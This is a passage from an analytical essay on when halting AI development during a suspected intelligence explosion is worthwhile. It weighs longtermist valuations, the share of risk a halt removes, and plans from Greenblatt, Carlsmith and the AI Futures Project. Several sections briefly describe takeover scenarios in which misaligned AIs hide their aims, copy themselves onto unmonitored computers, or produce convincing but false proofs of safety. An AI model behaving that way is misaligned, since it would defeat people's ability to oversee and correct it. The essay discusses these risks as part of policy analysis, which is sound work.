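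Some supporters of a pause reach a similar conclusion by comparing two dates. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034, and a 70% chance if people delay it until 2100 and use the time for safety research. Suppose also that 66 more years of disease, ageing and other avoidable suffering take 1% off the value of a good outcome, a share that would be smaller if the future were larger. The expected value of waiting is then 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69% of the value of a good outcome without the delay, compared with 50% for going ahead.

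This calculation leaves out other dangers that could destroy humanity's future before 2100, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If their combined risk is 0.5% a year, humanity has a 72% chance of getting through the 66 years. Waiting is then worth 0.69 × 0.72, or just under 50%, which removes the advantage of the pause. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence will arrive by 2034 if nobody stops it, so it doesn't establish how strong the signs of an explosion need to be.

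### Why the threshold levels off

A two-year halt poses the same problem on a smaller scale. If AI progress would eventually protect humanity from other existential risks, a halt leaves humanity exposed to them for two more years. Let r be the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from these other causes. The halt then puts about 2r of the future at risk, and the threshold becomes

**p\* = (C + 2r × F) / (a × q × (d + f × F))**

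Both the cost and the loss now grow with F. If r is 0.01% a year and F is one million, the extra cost is 0.0002 × 1,000,000, or 200. This is 20,000 times the reference cost, and it raises the threshold from 7 in 100 million to 0.13%.

| F | Threshold if r is ignored | Threshold if r is 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 (one future generation, as Jones values it) | 2.2% | 2.3% |
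| 100 | 0.07% | 0.20% |
| 12,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 0.13% |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 million | 0.13% |
| 120 trillion | 1 in 1.8 quadrillion | 0.13% |

Once F exceeds a few thousand, it cancels out and no longer affects the threshold for halting. The threshold is then the 0.02% chance of losing the future by waiting two years divided by the 15% chance of losing it by letting a real explosion continue, which gives 0.13%. People who believe the future holds 10¹⁴ lives should therefore halt on the same evidence as those who believe it holds 10²⁴. The thresholds in the middle column are too low for the largest futures even if there are no other dangers, because the loss from delay that Bostrom describes would alone keep the threshold above about 1 in 75 million.

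The threshold now depends on r, for which the evidence is poor. According to the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, most published estimates of existential risk imply at least 0.01% a year. The most pessimistic estimate he knows of, a 50% chance that humanity does not survive the century, implies about 0.7% a year and would put the threshold at about 9%. But these estimates include the risk from AI, which the halt suspends, so r should be lower. Toby Ord puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at 1 in 10,000 per century. If nothing else threatened humanity, the threshold would level off at about 1 in 75,000.

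A halt does this harm only if it postpones the end of the danger. If pandemics and wars will be just as threatening after advanced AI as before it, two years without AI progress do not leave humanity more exposed to them. As with medical cures, the harm counts toward C only if a halt would give up the extra safety whether or not an explosion is under way.

A halt could also do lasting damage. Beckstead (2023) points out in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that Bostrom's reasoning favours anything that improves humanity's long-term potential, not only lowering existential risk. By the same reasoning, the loss from any permanent harm caused by a halt grows with F. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a two-year halt turns into a permanent ban, and that a world without advanced AI achieves only half of the future's value. The expected loss is then 0.5% of the future's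 value, which puts the threshold at 3.3% or more. On a longtermist valuation, ensuring that a halt can end is therefore much more important than keeping it short.

### Danger that continues after AI

F may be much smaller than the population estimates suggest, because humanity may not survive long enough to have so many descendants. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *High risk, low reward*. In the simplest of his models, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect four more centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

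At 10 billion lives per century, a risk of 20% per century gives an F of about 5, a risk of 1% gives 120, and a risk of 0.1% gives 1,200. The corresponding thresholds in the example are 1.1%, 0.06% and 0.006%. These thresholds include no extra loss from waiting, because in this model AI does not make later centuries safer. With a population of this size, F would reach one million only if the risk fell to about 1 in 800,000 per century.

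The result is awkward for longtermists who believe that humanity is in great danger. In the model, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% has the same value as halving it from 2% to 1%. The first change prevents ten times as much risk, but if every later century is also ten times as dangerous, the future it protects is only a tenth as long. The problem arises only for people who think that danger in general will stay high. Someone can expect an intelligence explosion to be very dangerous and still expect a long future for those who get past it.

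*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the same correction to the large population estimates. A 20% risk per century reduces 10¹⁴ future lives to 40 billion if humanity stays on Earth, and 10²⁷ lives to 4 × 10¹⁹ if it fills the Solar System. The latter still gives an F of about 5 billion, but that calculation generously assumes that the population is at full size from the start. At 20% per century, humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries, and settling the Solar System could take longer.

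Growth can offset some of the risk. If the value of a century rises with the square of the time elapsed, F at a 20% risk is about 220 instead of 5. At a 1% risk, it is over two million. Low risk and fast growth reinforce each other because later centuries are more valuable, and a species in constant danger is less likely to reach them.

### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists usually reply that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. On this view, the risk is high now because technology has made people powerful before they have learned to control it, but the risk will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad agrees that this could restore a very large F, provided that the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Putting 20% per century into his formula for the dangerous period, with 10 billion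 lives in each century, gives these values of F:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78 | 17 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 770 | 130 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 7,700 | 1,300 | 5 |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day this year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

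Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for thinking that the dangerous period will be short. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how this would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that, as in Jones's model, people value safety more as they get richer, so they spend more on it until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could direct one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that countries spend the right amount on safety, although each would prefer to leave the expense to others.

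Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural causes make up very little of the one-in-six total existential risk that Ord estimates for this century. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most for a halt, which is that AI itself will end the perils, for instance by giving a single authority the means to manage every other risk. In that case F could be enormous, but a halt would also delay the safety that AI would bring, and the threshold would level off as before. The same applies if humanity needs advanced AI to settle space, because humanity might die out during each extra year of waiting. A threshold of 7 in 100 million therefore requires a huge future whose safety and population do not depend on AI.

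In the example, r is 0.01% a year, or roughly 1% per century. The threshold is 0.13% if AI ends the other dangers. If the dangers continue forever and humanity stays on Earth, F is 120 and the threshold is 0.06%. So two people who disagree completely about the time of perils may still agree that a halt is worthwhile at a probability of around one in a thousand.

### How many people will be born

Estimates based on how many people the Earth could feed may be far too high, because birth rates in most countries are already too low to keep populations stable. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles worldwide at 1.66 children per woman. On that projection, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, which makes F about 3 and the threshold 1.7%. With 1.8 children per woman, the total is still about 30 billion.

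Population could recover if groups that have many children make up a growing share of humanity, or if technology makes children easier to raise. Thorstad thinks neither is likely to reverse the trend soon. Fertility is falling even in the groups that have the most children, and those children often don't want large families themselves. Washing machines and shorter working hours made raising children easier, but fertility kept falling.

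This argument is strong evidence about the next century or two, but weaker about a future shaped by advanced AI. It assumes that people's reasons for having children will stay much the same for hundreds of years. It also leaves out digital minds, and Thorstad accepts that their populations might grow very differently. A 1% chance of the Earthbound scenario with 10¹⁴ lives adds 120 to F, 40 times as much as the whole projection. Falling fertility therefore makes F small only for someone who is nearly certain that it will continue.

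### How long preventing a catastrophe makes a difference

The benefit of preventing a catastrophe lasts only until a later event would have made the outcome the same anyway. Tarsney calls this a nullifying event. Humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe but die out in a different one 10,000 years later. Or, if the AI catastrophe did happen, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and replace the civilisation that was lost.

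Nullifying events work like a discount rate. At a rate of 0.01% a year, the chance that the rescue still makes a difference is about 37% after 10,000 years and less than 1 in 20,000 after 100,000 years. Tarsney calculates the value of survival in two models. In the first, humanity stays in the Solar System and produces as much value each year as it does now. In the second, humanity expands in all directions from about the year 3000 at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average.

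Tarsney multiplies the value of survival by the tiny effect of spending $1 million on safety. Dividing by that effect gives the value of survival itself. Converting it into lives of 100 years then gives the following values of F, for a humanity that has reached the year 3000:

| Nullifying events per year | F if humanity stays in the Solar System | F if humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 200 |
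| 0.01% | 70 | 2 million |
| 0.001% | 700 | 20 billion |
| 0.0001% | 7,000 | 29 trillion |

In the first model, F rises tenfold when nullifying events become ten times rarer. In the second, it can rise 10,000-fold, because a civilisation that lasts ten times as long also settles about a thousand times as many stars. The long-run rate of catastrophes therefore affects F more than almost anything else in the model, and nobody knows what it is. Tarsney thinks it is probably below 1% a year, but sees no clear reason to rule out values near zero.

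The speed of settlement also makes a large difference. Thorstad objects that settlers would have no reason to move on until a new planet became crowded, which might take a thousand years. With stars about five light-years apart, humanity would then spread at only 0.5% of the speed of light. At this speed and a yearly rate of 0.01%, F in Tarsney's model falls from two million to about 320, of which the Solar System contributes 70.

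Uncertainty about the rate of nullifying events favours a large F, because we should average F rather than the rate. Suppose humanity stays in the Solar System, and there is a 99% chance that the rate is 0.1% a year and a 1% chance that it is 0.0001%. The average F is then about 80, although the most likely value is 7. The same holds for the time of perils. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the version with an F of 7,700, and otherwise expects an F of 5, should use about 775. Most of this value comes from the less likely possibility, and many people would refuse to let that possibility decide the matter if it were remote enough.

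### Discounting future lives

Economists routinely discount future benefits by a few percent a year, partly because people will probably be richer later, so a dollar will matter less to them, and partly because the benefits may never arrive. Neither reason justifies counting a future person's life for less. The first concerns money, and the models of Thorstad and Tarsney already include the chance that the benefits never arrive.

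Some economists also apply pure time preference, giving less weight to a benefit simply because it comes later. At 1% a year, an endless future with today's population is worth no more than 100 undiscounted years of it, so F is about 1 and the threshold is 3.3%. At 0.1% a year, F is about 10 and the threshold is 0.6%. Settling the stars hardly changes the figures at 1%, because discounting would remove almost all of its value by the time humanity got there.

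Many philosophers find pure time preference hard to defend. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as roughly 21,000 deaths in a thousand years, and it is hard to see how the date alone could make people matter so much less. A milder position is to care more about one's own children and grandchildren than about strangers in the distant future. This also makes F small, but it rests on personal ties and does not imply that the strangers' lives are worth less. A government that represents people with such ties could reasonably give a lot of weight to the next two or three generations and very little to later ones.

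### Whether creating happy people has value

Many people think that it is good to make people happy but neither good nor bad to create more happy people. On this view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the empty future after an extinction is not a loss. F is then zero for extinction, and the threshold returns to 6.7%. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that if extinction mainly took about 40 years from each living person, it would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, and preventing it would be very important but not overriding.

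A longtermist can reply that people would still exist after some existential catastrophes. Southan (2022) notes in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* that Greaves and MacAskill also rest their case on improving the lives of people who will exist in any event. Greenblatt estimates that a quarter of AI takeovers end in extinction. If humanity survives the rest in its full numbers but with lives half as good, and only the worse lives count as a loss, f is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38. With F at one million, this raises the threshold by less than a factor of three.

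This reply faces the non-identity problem. A takeover would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations entirely different people would be alive. The takeover would not have made their lives worse, because without it they would never have existed. Someone who counts a loss only when it makes a particular person worse off must then set F close to zero for takeovers as well. Most people would find this view hard to accept, since it also implies that ruining the climate for people born in 200 years harms none of them, provided their lives are still worth living.

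F could even be negative. Many people who see no value in creating happy people still think it is bad to create miserable ones, and a long future might contain both. Greaves and Tarsney assume that extinction would be very bad, as longtermists usually do, but cite philosophers who disagree. If the future's suffering outweighed its happiness by twice the value of the present generation, F would be −2. Extinction would then have a severity of 1 − 2 = −1, and people who accepted that estimate should not halt an explosion to prevent extinction. They might still halt one to prevent a takeover that led to even more suffering.

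Few people are certain how much future lives count. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the view that they count fully, with F at one million, and a 90% chance to the view that they count for nothing. The average F is then 100,000. If r is ignored, the threshold rises tenfold, to about 1 in 1.5 million. If r is 0.01% a year, the threshold stays at 0.13%, because the doubt reduces the long-run downside of waiting by the same factor as the loss. This averaging assumes that both moral views can be put on the same scale of value, which philosophers dispute.

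## How much of the risk a timely halt would remove

However bad a catastrophe would be, a halt is worth only the part of the loss that it prevents. A future of 10²⁴ lives gives no reason to stop AI development for two years if the same catastrophe destroys that future when development resumes. The avertable share, a, is the fraction of the risk that the halt removes for good:

**a = (risk without a halt − risk with a halt) / risk without a halt**

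The risk with a halt includes the risk after the halt ends. Suppose an unhalted explosion has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a two-year halt passes without incident but development then resumes with a 20% chance of catastrophe, the halt removes one third of the risk, so a is one third. Counting only the two safe years would put a at 1 and make the threshold three times too low.

### Risk removed and risk postponed

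If the danger is still 30% when development resumes, the halt has only postponed it, and a is zero. Postponement has some value for people now alive, because those who would have died in the catastrophe live two years longer. They have about 40 years left on average, so two years are worth about 5% of what they would lose to extinction. With q at 30%, the gain is 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. This exceeds the reference cost of 0.01, so postponement alone would justify a halt if the probability of an explosion were above 67%. With q at 10%, the gain is 0.005, and the halt would not be worthwhile even if an explosion were certain.

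A two-year halt becomes a net loss if a successful explosion would let people live another 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes in his timing models. During the halt, 1.5% of people die, and in the 70% of cases where the explosion would have gone well, each of them misses about 1,400 years of life. Averaged over all cases and everyone alive, that is a loss of almost 15 years per person. In return, people get two more years of ordinary life.

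For a longtermist, merely postponing extinction is worth almost nothing. If the future is worth a million times as much as the present generation, two more years of life for people now alive equal about 5 parts in 100 million of the loss from extinction. A halt is therefore worth much to a longtermist only if it makes extinction less likely, which depends on what people do with the time.

### The case for two well-timed years

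Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 30% and thinks a well-timed two-year halt would cut it by about half, or maybe a third. The best time to halt would be when AIs can do all the work that matters for safety. Developers would then stop making their systems more generally capable, but could keep selling them, find new uses for them and perhaps make them cheaper to run.

Greenblatt thinks that without a halt, AIs could go from matching human experts at AI research to far surpassing them in less than a year, and possibly in less than four months. During those months, developers would have to hand safety research over to AIs before having much experience of how such systems behave. He expects developers to spend between 3% and 20% of their effort on safety, and uses 7% in his example. A halt could turn a few months at 7% into two years at 70%, which is roughly ten times as much time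 and ten times the share of effort.

Multiplying the two gives about a hundred times as much safety work at the critical stage. The work would not have to be very productive to achieve the reduction in risk that Greenblatt expects. A hundredfold increase would halve the risk if each tenfold increase cut it by 29%, or reduce it by a third if each tenfold increase cut it by 18%. This assumes that time and effort are interchangeable, which is only partly true. Extra researchers are a poor substitute for extra months because some experiments cannot begin until others have finished.

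Greenblatt also calculates how much a halt would have to lower the chance of a takeover to be worthwhile for people now alive. He assumes that a year of delay is as bad as the deaths of 0.5% of people, the same figure used in the reference cost, and that a takeover is about as bad as the deaths of 60%. A year of delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.5 / 60, or 0.83 percentage points. That is about 1/36 of a 30% risk, which he rounds to 1/40.

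To break even, a two-year halt would have to remove twice as much, or 1/18 of the risk. Greenblatt's estimates, a third to a half, are six to nine times that. With q at 0.3 and S at 0.6, the action threshold is 11% if the halt removes half of the risk and 17% if it removes a third. If the halt removes only 1/18, the threshold is 100%, because 1/18 is the break-even share when the explosion is certain to be real.

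The person Greenblatt was trying to persuade doubts that a pause would produce much useful safety research. This sceptic thinks researchers learn what goes wrong with AI by building new systems and watching people use them, so a pause would stop that learning. The sceptic also puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at only 4%. At that estimate, a one-year halt would have to remove an eighth of the risk to break even.

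Greenblatt replies that his halt would let people go on using AI in new ways, so researchers would still learn from experience. He adds that a very fast explosion would interrupt this learning anyway, since each system would be out of date before anyone understood it. His reply is convincing only if the explosion would be that fast. He proposes slowing progress only enough that AI takes at least two and a half years to go from human level to far beyond it. If it would take five years without a slowdown, developers would already have time to learn, and he would not want one. Nobody has yet paused frontier AI development long enough to show how much researchers would learn.

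### Time, effort and political will

In 2025 Greenblatt also estimated how takeover risk depends on how hard the world tries to avoid it. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports his two main figures, about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove 84% of the risk, though Greenblatt has since revised his estimates and now expects a smaller reduction.

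He is one of six people who wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a version of Plan A. The group compared this plan with several alternatives. The estimates come from Eli Lifland, another of the six, as reported in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). The "takeoff" is the time between AIs that can automate coding and AIs that could take over the world. The last column, calculated from Lifland's figures, shows how much of Plan D's risk each plan would remove.

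| Plan | Takeoff | Takeover risk | Share of Plan D's risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 63% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 33% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 27% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | None |

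Extra time cannot explain all of these differences in risk. Plan C lasts only about a month longer than Plan D, but its risk is 15 percentage points lower, presumably because the leading company takes safety more seriously. Plan A provides six times as much time as Plan D, but 5,000 times as many years of work by safety researchers and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. It also requires companies to publish nearly all their research so that outsiders can check it.

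A government that could negotiate and enforce Plan A would probably handle AI carefully in other ways too. The 63% is therefore too high for a halt ordered by a reluctant government that lets the companies use the time as they like. Such a halt might provide two years and still achieve little more than Plan C.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and his co-authors disagree with them. Their estimates of the takeover risk under Plan D range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project). Their estimates under Plan A are all between 19% and 30%. Plan A would therefore remove between 33% and 58% of the risk on Greenblatt's view, and between 67% and 79% on Kokotajlo's. The group disagrees much more about the risk from racing than about the risk that remains under Plan A, so its most pessimistic members also expect a slowdown to remove the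 most risk.

Most of the group's estimates assume that governments attempt the plan, but the group gives Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. Anyone deciding on a halt should base the decision on the share of risk that the available halt would remove, even if a better one is imaginable.

### A few years, a decade or several decades

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a break-even calculation similar to Greenblatt's in a 2026 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would immediately end both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile for humanity's survival if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 percentage points, and for the lives of individuals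 if it lowered that risk by 1 percentage point.

Carlsmith thinks a halt could easily achieve this for a few years, though perhaps not for decades, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. He warns against expecting a single pause to solve the problem. Restrictions would work better as a series of gates, where developers must show that each new level of capability is safe before they move on. Gates would avert more of the risk than a single halt because they also reduce the danger that remains after the first pause.

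The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence by about a decade. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to a verified slowdown. By 2035 AIs match the best human experts in every field, and progress then stops for about five years while those AIs, in heavily guarded data centres, work out how to make more capable systems trustworthy. Superintelligence arrives in about 2040 instead of 2030.

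In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo explains why a few months would not be enough. A misaligned AI that understands its situation could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so researchers cannot rely on seeing a failure and correcting it. Developers may also change how they build AI several times before superintelligence, and each change could force them to stop, investigate and repeat some of the training. He doubts that human researchers could finish the work in ten years without help, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs that think a hundred times as fast as humans might finish it in a few years. Even if the world adopts Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

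Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a much longer halt. They argue that today's researchers are not intelligent enough to solve the problem, and that humanity should use the time to create people who are. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to human biology, since the enhanced people would have to grow up before doing the research. Copying human brains into computers might eventually be faster, but he thinks the technology is far off. Other researchers at MIRI think understanding advanced AI well enough to build it safely could take decades.

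If they are right, a two-year halt removes almost none of the risk. Suppose an unhalted explosion has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that a two-year halt would remove 2% of this risk but a 20-year halt would remove 80%. If each year of halt loses 0.5% of the value at stake, the 20-year halt loses 0.10 of it instead of 0.01. Its threshold is still much lower, at 0.10 / (0.8 × 0.9), or 14%, compared with 56% for the two-year halt. But the long halt may not last. If it has only a one-in-four chance of removing the 80%, and otherwise loses just as much value but achieves nothing, its threshold is also 56%.

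This is the main reason the AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to an indefinite halt. Its members are sympathetic to a complete shutdown and think it might even be better. But they expect that even a well-run shutdown could collapse within about a decade, and that safety research would have made less progress by then because researchers would have had only weaker AIs to study. A shutdown would be simpler to run, however, so inexpert regulators would be less likely to get it wrong.

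In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing for *AI 2040*, gives examples of arms agreements that did not last. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. AI agreements would also become harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improve. If ordinary university computers could one day train a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find every project.

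The choice between a halt of years and one of decades depends mostly on whether people can trust AIs of roughly human ability to help with safety research. If they can, ten years might provide more research than human scientists could do in centuries. If the AIs are secretly unreliable, they might instead produce a convincing but false proof of safety, and the group's estimate that 63% of the risk is avertable would be far too high.

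### When waiting becomes the greater danger

A halt can also last too long, because it prolongs humanity's exposure to other existential risks that safe superintelligence might end. A simple model shows when this added risk outweighs the safety progress made during the halt.

Let x be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if developers launch it now, and let r again be the yearly risk from other causes. Humanity gets through safely if nothing else destroys it during the wait and the launch then goes well. After t years, the probability of both is

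**e^(−rt) × (1 − x)**

Waiting another year reduces x but also uses up a year of exposure to r. It improves the odds as long as x falls by more than r × (1 − x) in that year. If safety research lowers x by a constant proportion g each year, the best time to launch is when x has fallen to about

**r / (g + r)**

With r at 0.1% and g at 10%, this is about 1%. If the risk starts at 30%, it takes 33 years to fall to that level. The table gives the best wait for other values, with the same initial risk.

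| Yearly risk from other causes | Risk from AI falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 340 years | 55 years | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 119 years | 33 years | 8 years |
| 1% | No wait | 12 years | 4 years |

These waits are far longer than those in Bostrom's timing models because only humanity's survival counts here, and humanity is much less likely to die out in a given year than an individual is to die. They also depend on research continuing to lower the risk by the same percentage for decades. If progress slowed after a few years, the best wait would be shorter.

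Two years is less than the best wait in every case but one, but a halt of that length may not remove much of the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a two-year halt lowers it from 30% to 24.3%, which removes only 19% of it (a = 0.19). To halve the risk in two years, as Greenblatt hopes, safety research has to lower it by 29% a year. His estimate therefore depends on the AIs available during the halt greatly speeding up that research.

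The yearly risk from other causes, r, may be higher than usual just before superintelligence. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that early AI systems could make engineered pandemics more likely before better AI provides a defence, and that great powers may be especially likely to go to war while they compete to be first. If r rose from 0.1% to 1%, the best wait with 10% progress would fall from 33 years to 12. Carlsmith adds that the risk could instead be lower if people used the AIs they already had to strengthen their defences.

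The best time to resume also depends on who decides. A government that fears a nuclear attack may act as if r were 1% a year, because it cares about its own survival. It would launch once the risk from AI had fallen from an initial 30% to about 9%, so the halt would remove 71% of the risk. For humanity as a whole, with r at 0.1%, it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to 1%, which would remove 97% of it.

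Carlsmith therefore objects to some of the demands that supporters of a halt make. They sometimes want development to stop even if the risk is 1% or less, and to resume only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming scientific consensus. In the model, waiting also causes losses, and removing the last fraction of a percentage point of risk can take so long that these losses outweigh the added safety.

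### Halts that come too late

A halt takes time to agree and enforce, and a delay of a few months may matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for Plan D, AI research runs at five times today's pace in early 2030, 25 times by the middle of the year and between 250 and 2,000 times by the end of it. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031. A government that saw the fivefold speedup and took a year to negotiate a halt would by then face a system that could outmanoeuvre it.

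By then, a halt might remove almost none of the risk. Stopping new training runs would not stop capable AIs that are already running, and those AIs might have copied themselves onto computers that nobody is monitoring. The halt would also rely on advanced AIs to do much of the safety research. If those AIs were already misaligned and good at hiding it, two more years of their work might make developers more confident without reducing the risk.

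Halting very early also removes less of the risk, for the reasons Bostrom gives in favour of a late pause. The share of the risk that a halt would remove therefore probably rises as AI gets close to being able to automate safety research, then drops sharply once people begin to lose control.

Waiting for better evidence therefore increases the risk. Suppose that a halt ordered now would remove half of a 30% takeover risk, while one ordered in six months would remove a tenth. With S at 0.6, the probability of an explosion needed to justify a halt is 11% now and 56% later. If that probability rose from 20% to 80% in that time, halting would be justified at both dates. But if the explosion was real, the earlier halt would leave 15 percentage points of takeover risk and the later one 27. An evidence standard that seems cautious, such as requiring an explosion to be more likely than not, could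 guarantee that the halt comes too late.

When it is uncertain whether a halt would arrive in time, a is the average share of the risk it would remove. If there is a 40% chance that the halt would come early enough to halve the risk, and it would otherwise achieve nothing, a is 0.2 and the threshold is 28%.

### A faster race afterwards

Even a halt that begins in time can fail later, and the race that follows may be more dangerous than the one it interrupted. Kokotajlo points out that companies would keep adding computing power while a deal was in force. If the deal then broke down, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as at the start, and an explosion would be correspondingly faster. A commenter on *AI 2040* makes the same criticism of that scenario's indefinite halt, which lets chip factories keep expanding. The commenter would rather reduce the number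 of chips and ban research into more efficient ones, so that anyone who left the deal would take as long as possible to restart.

Plan A tries to solve this by making new data centres easy to destroy. China would build its new ones in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival country could seize them if the deal collapsed. The owner would presumably destroy its chips first, leaving both countries with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. It seems unlikely that either government would accept this arrangement, but without some way of removing the extra chips, a halt that collapsed could leave the risk higher than if there had been no halt.

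Suppose a halt has a 60% chance of lasting two years and halving a 30% risk. Otherwise it collapses, and the faster race that follows has a 36% risk. The average risk is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 36%, or 23.4%. The halt removes 22% of the original risk, less than half the 50% it would remove if it were certain to last. If the chance of collapse were above about 71%, the halt would increase the risk.

### Rivals who carry on

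A country that halts alone may let a less careful developer build superintelligence first. In Carlsmith's illustration, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if neither country rushes.

If both countries stop, the risk falls from 50% to 10%, and a is 0.8. If only the first stops, the risk rises from 50% to 60%, and a is −0.2. A halt with a negative a adds to the risk, so it can't be justified however likely an explosion is. But in this example, the first country lowers the risk by halting as long as there is more than a 20% chance that its rival also stops.

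Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will, than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A country that expects its rival to stop may want to stop too, because racing alone could still kill its own citizens. If so, loudly predicting that the rival will cheat could be enough to start the race both sides fear. But a country whose leaders don't believe in the danger would race anyway.

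Smaller or secret projects could also catch up with a leader that stops. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the level where the leader stopped in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though AIs that help with the research could speed it up.

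The AI Futures Project is less worried about secret projects. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than ten years to turn them into a decisive advantage. Gaining a decisive advantage is harder than catching up with a system that has stopped improving, so the two estimates are compatible. Both suggest that a two-year halt is far easier to enforce than a 20-year one.

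The same group now sees more value in one country acting first. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should start with domestic regulation and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. They can train their models on the output of more capable American ones, and they benefit when American methods leak. A slowdown in the United States would slow China too. The more the followers depend on the leader, the less likely a halt by the leader alone is to have a negative a.

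Deciding when it is safe to resume could undo some of this advantage. Inspectors from several countries would have to study the most advanced systems, and Carlsmith worries that they would pass secrets to covert projects at home. Plan A avoids this problem by making nearly all research public. One reader of *AI 2040* objects that anyone could then use the published methods to improve models they had already downloaded, perhaps to a dangerous level.

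### Who controls the halt

The institutions that enforce a halt could become dangerous themselves. Carlsmith worries most that an international halt would put AI development under the control of a single project or a single military power. National regulators are less of a concern, since an aviation authority can approve aircraft without building any. There may be no neutral authority between rival countries, so the power to stop others could end up with whoever already has the strongest AI.

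A permanent dictatorship could destroy much of humanity's potential, so it belongs in the same calculation as a takeover by AIs. Suppose a halt cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 30% to 20% but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 20%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the total risk rises from 35% to 40%, and a is −0.14. If the dictatorship is only half as bad, the halt reduces the expected loss, but by less than 8%.

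Greenblatt thinks a well-timed slowdown would probably reduce the concentration of power. In a very fast explosion, the few people in charge of the leading project could gain an enormous advantage before anyone else could react. A slower one would give governments, courts and competitors time to notice what was happening and resist. He also expects AI development to be so concentrated already that enforcing a halt of one or two years would require little more centralisation.

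This reasoning is stronger for a short halt than for a long one. Preventing large training runs for two years mainly requires controlling a few chip factories and very large data centres. After 20 years of better algorithms and cheaper chips, inspectors might have to monitor researchers and ordinary computers worldwide. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to suppress secret research on algorithms much more frightening than controls on chips, even if AI could help protect people's privacy.

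## Whether very large losses can be used in the calculation

If waiting does not itself endanger the future, the action threshold falls towards zero as the loss grows. At the reference cost, with a 30% chance of catastrophe and a halt that removes half of the risk, the threshold is one in ten million if the future is worth about 670,000 times as much as the lives of people now alive. For anyone who accepts that valuation, more evidence would not change the decision, because nothing they could realistically learn would push the probability of an explosion that low.

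### Evidence that cannot change the decision

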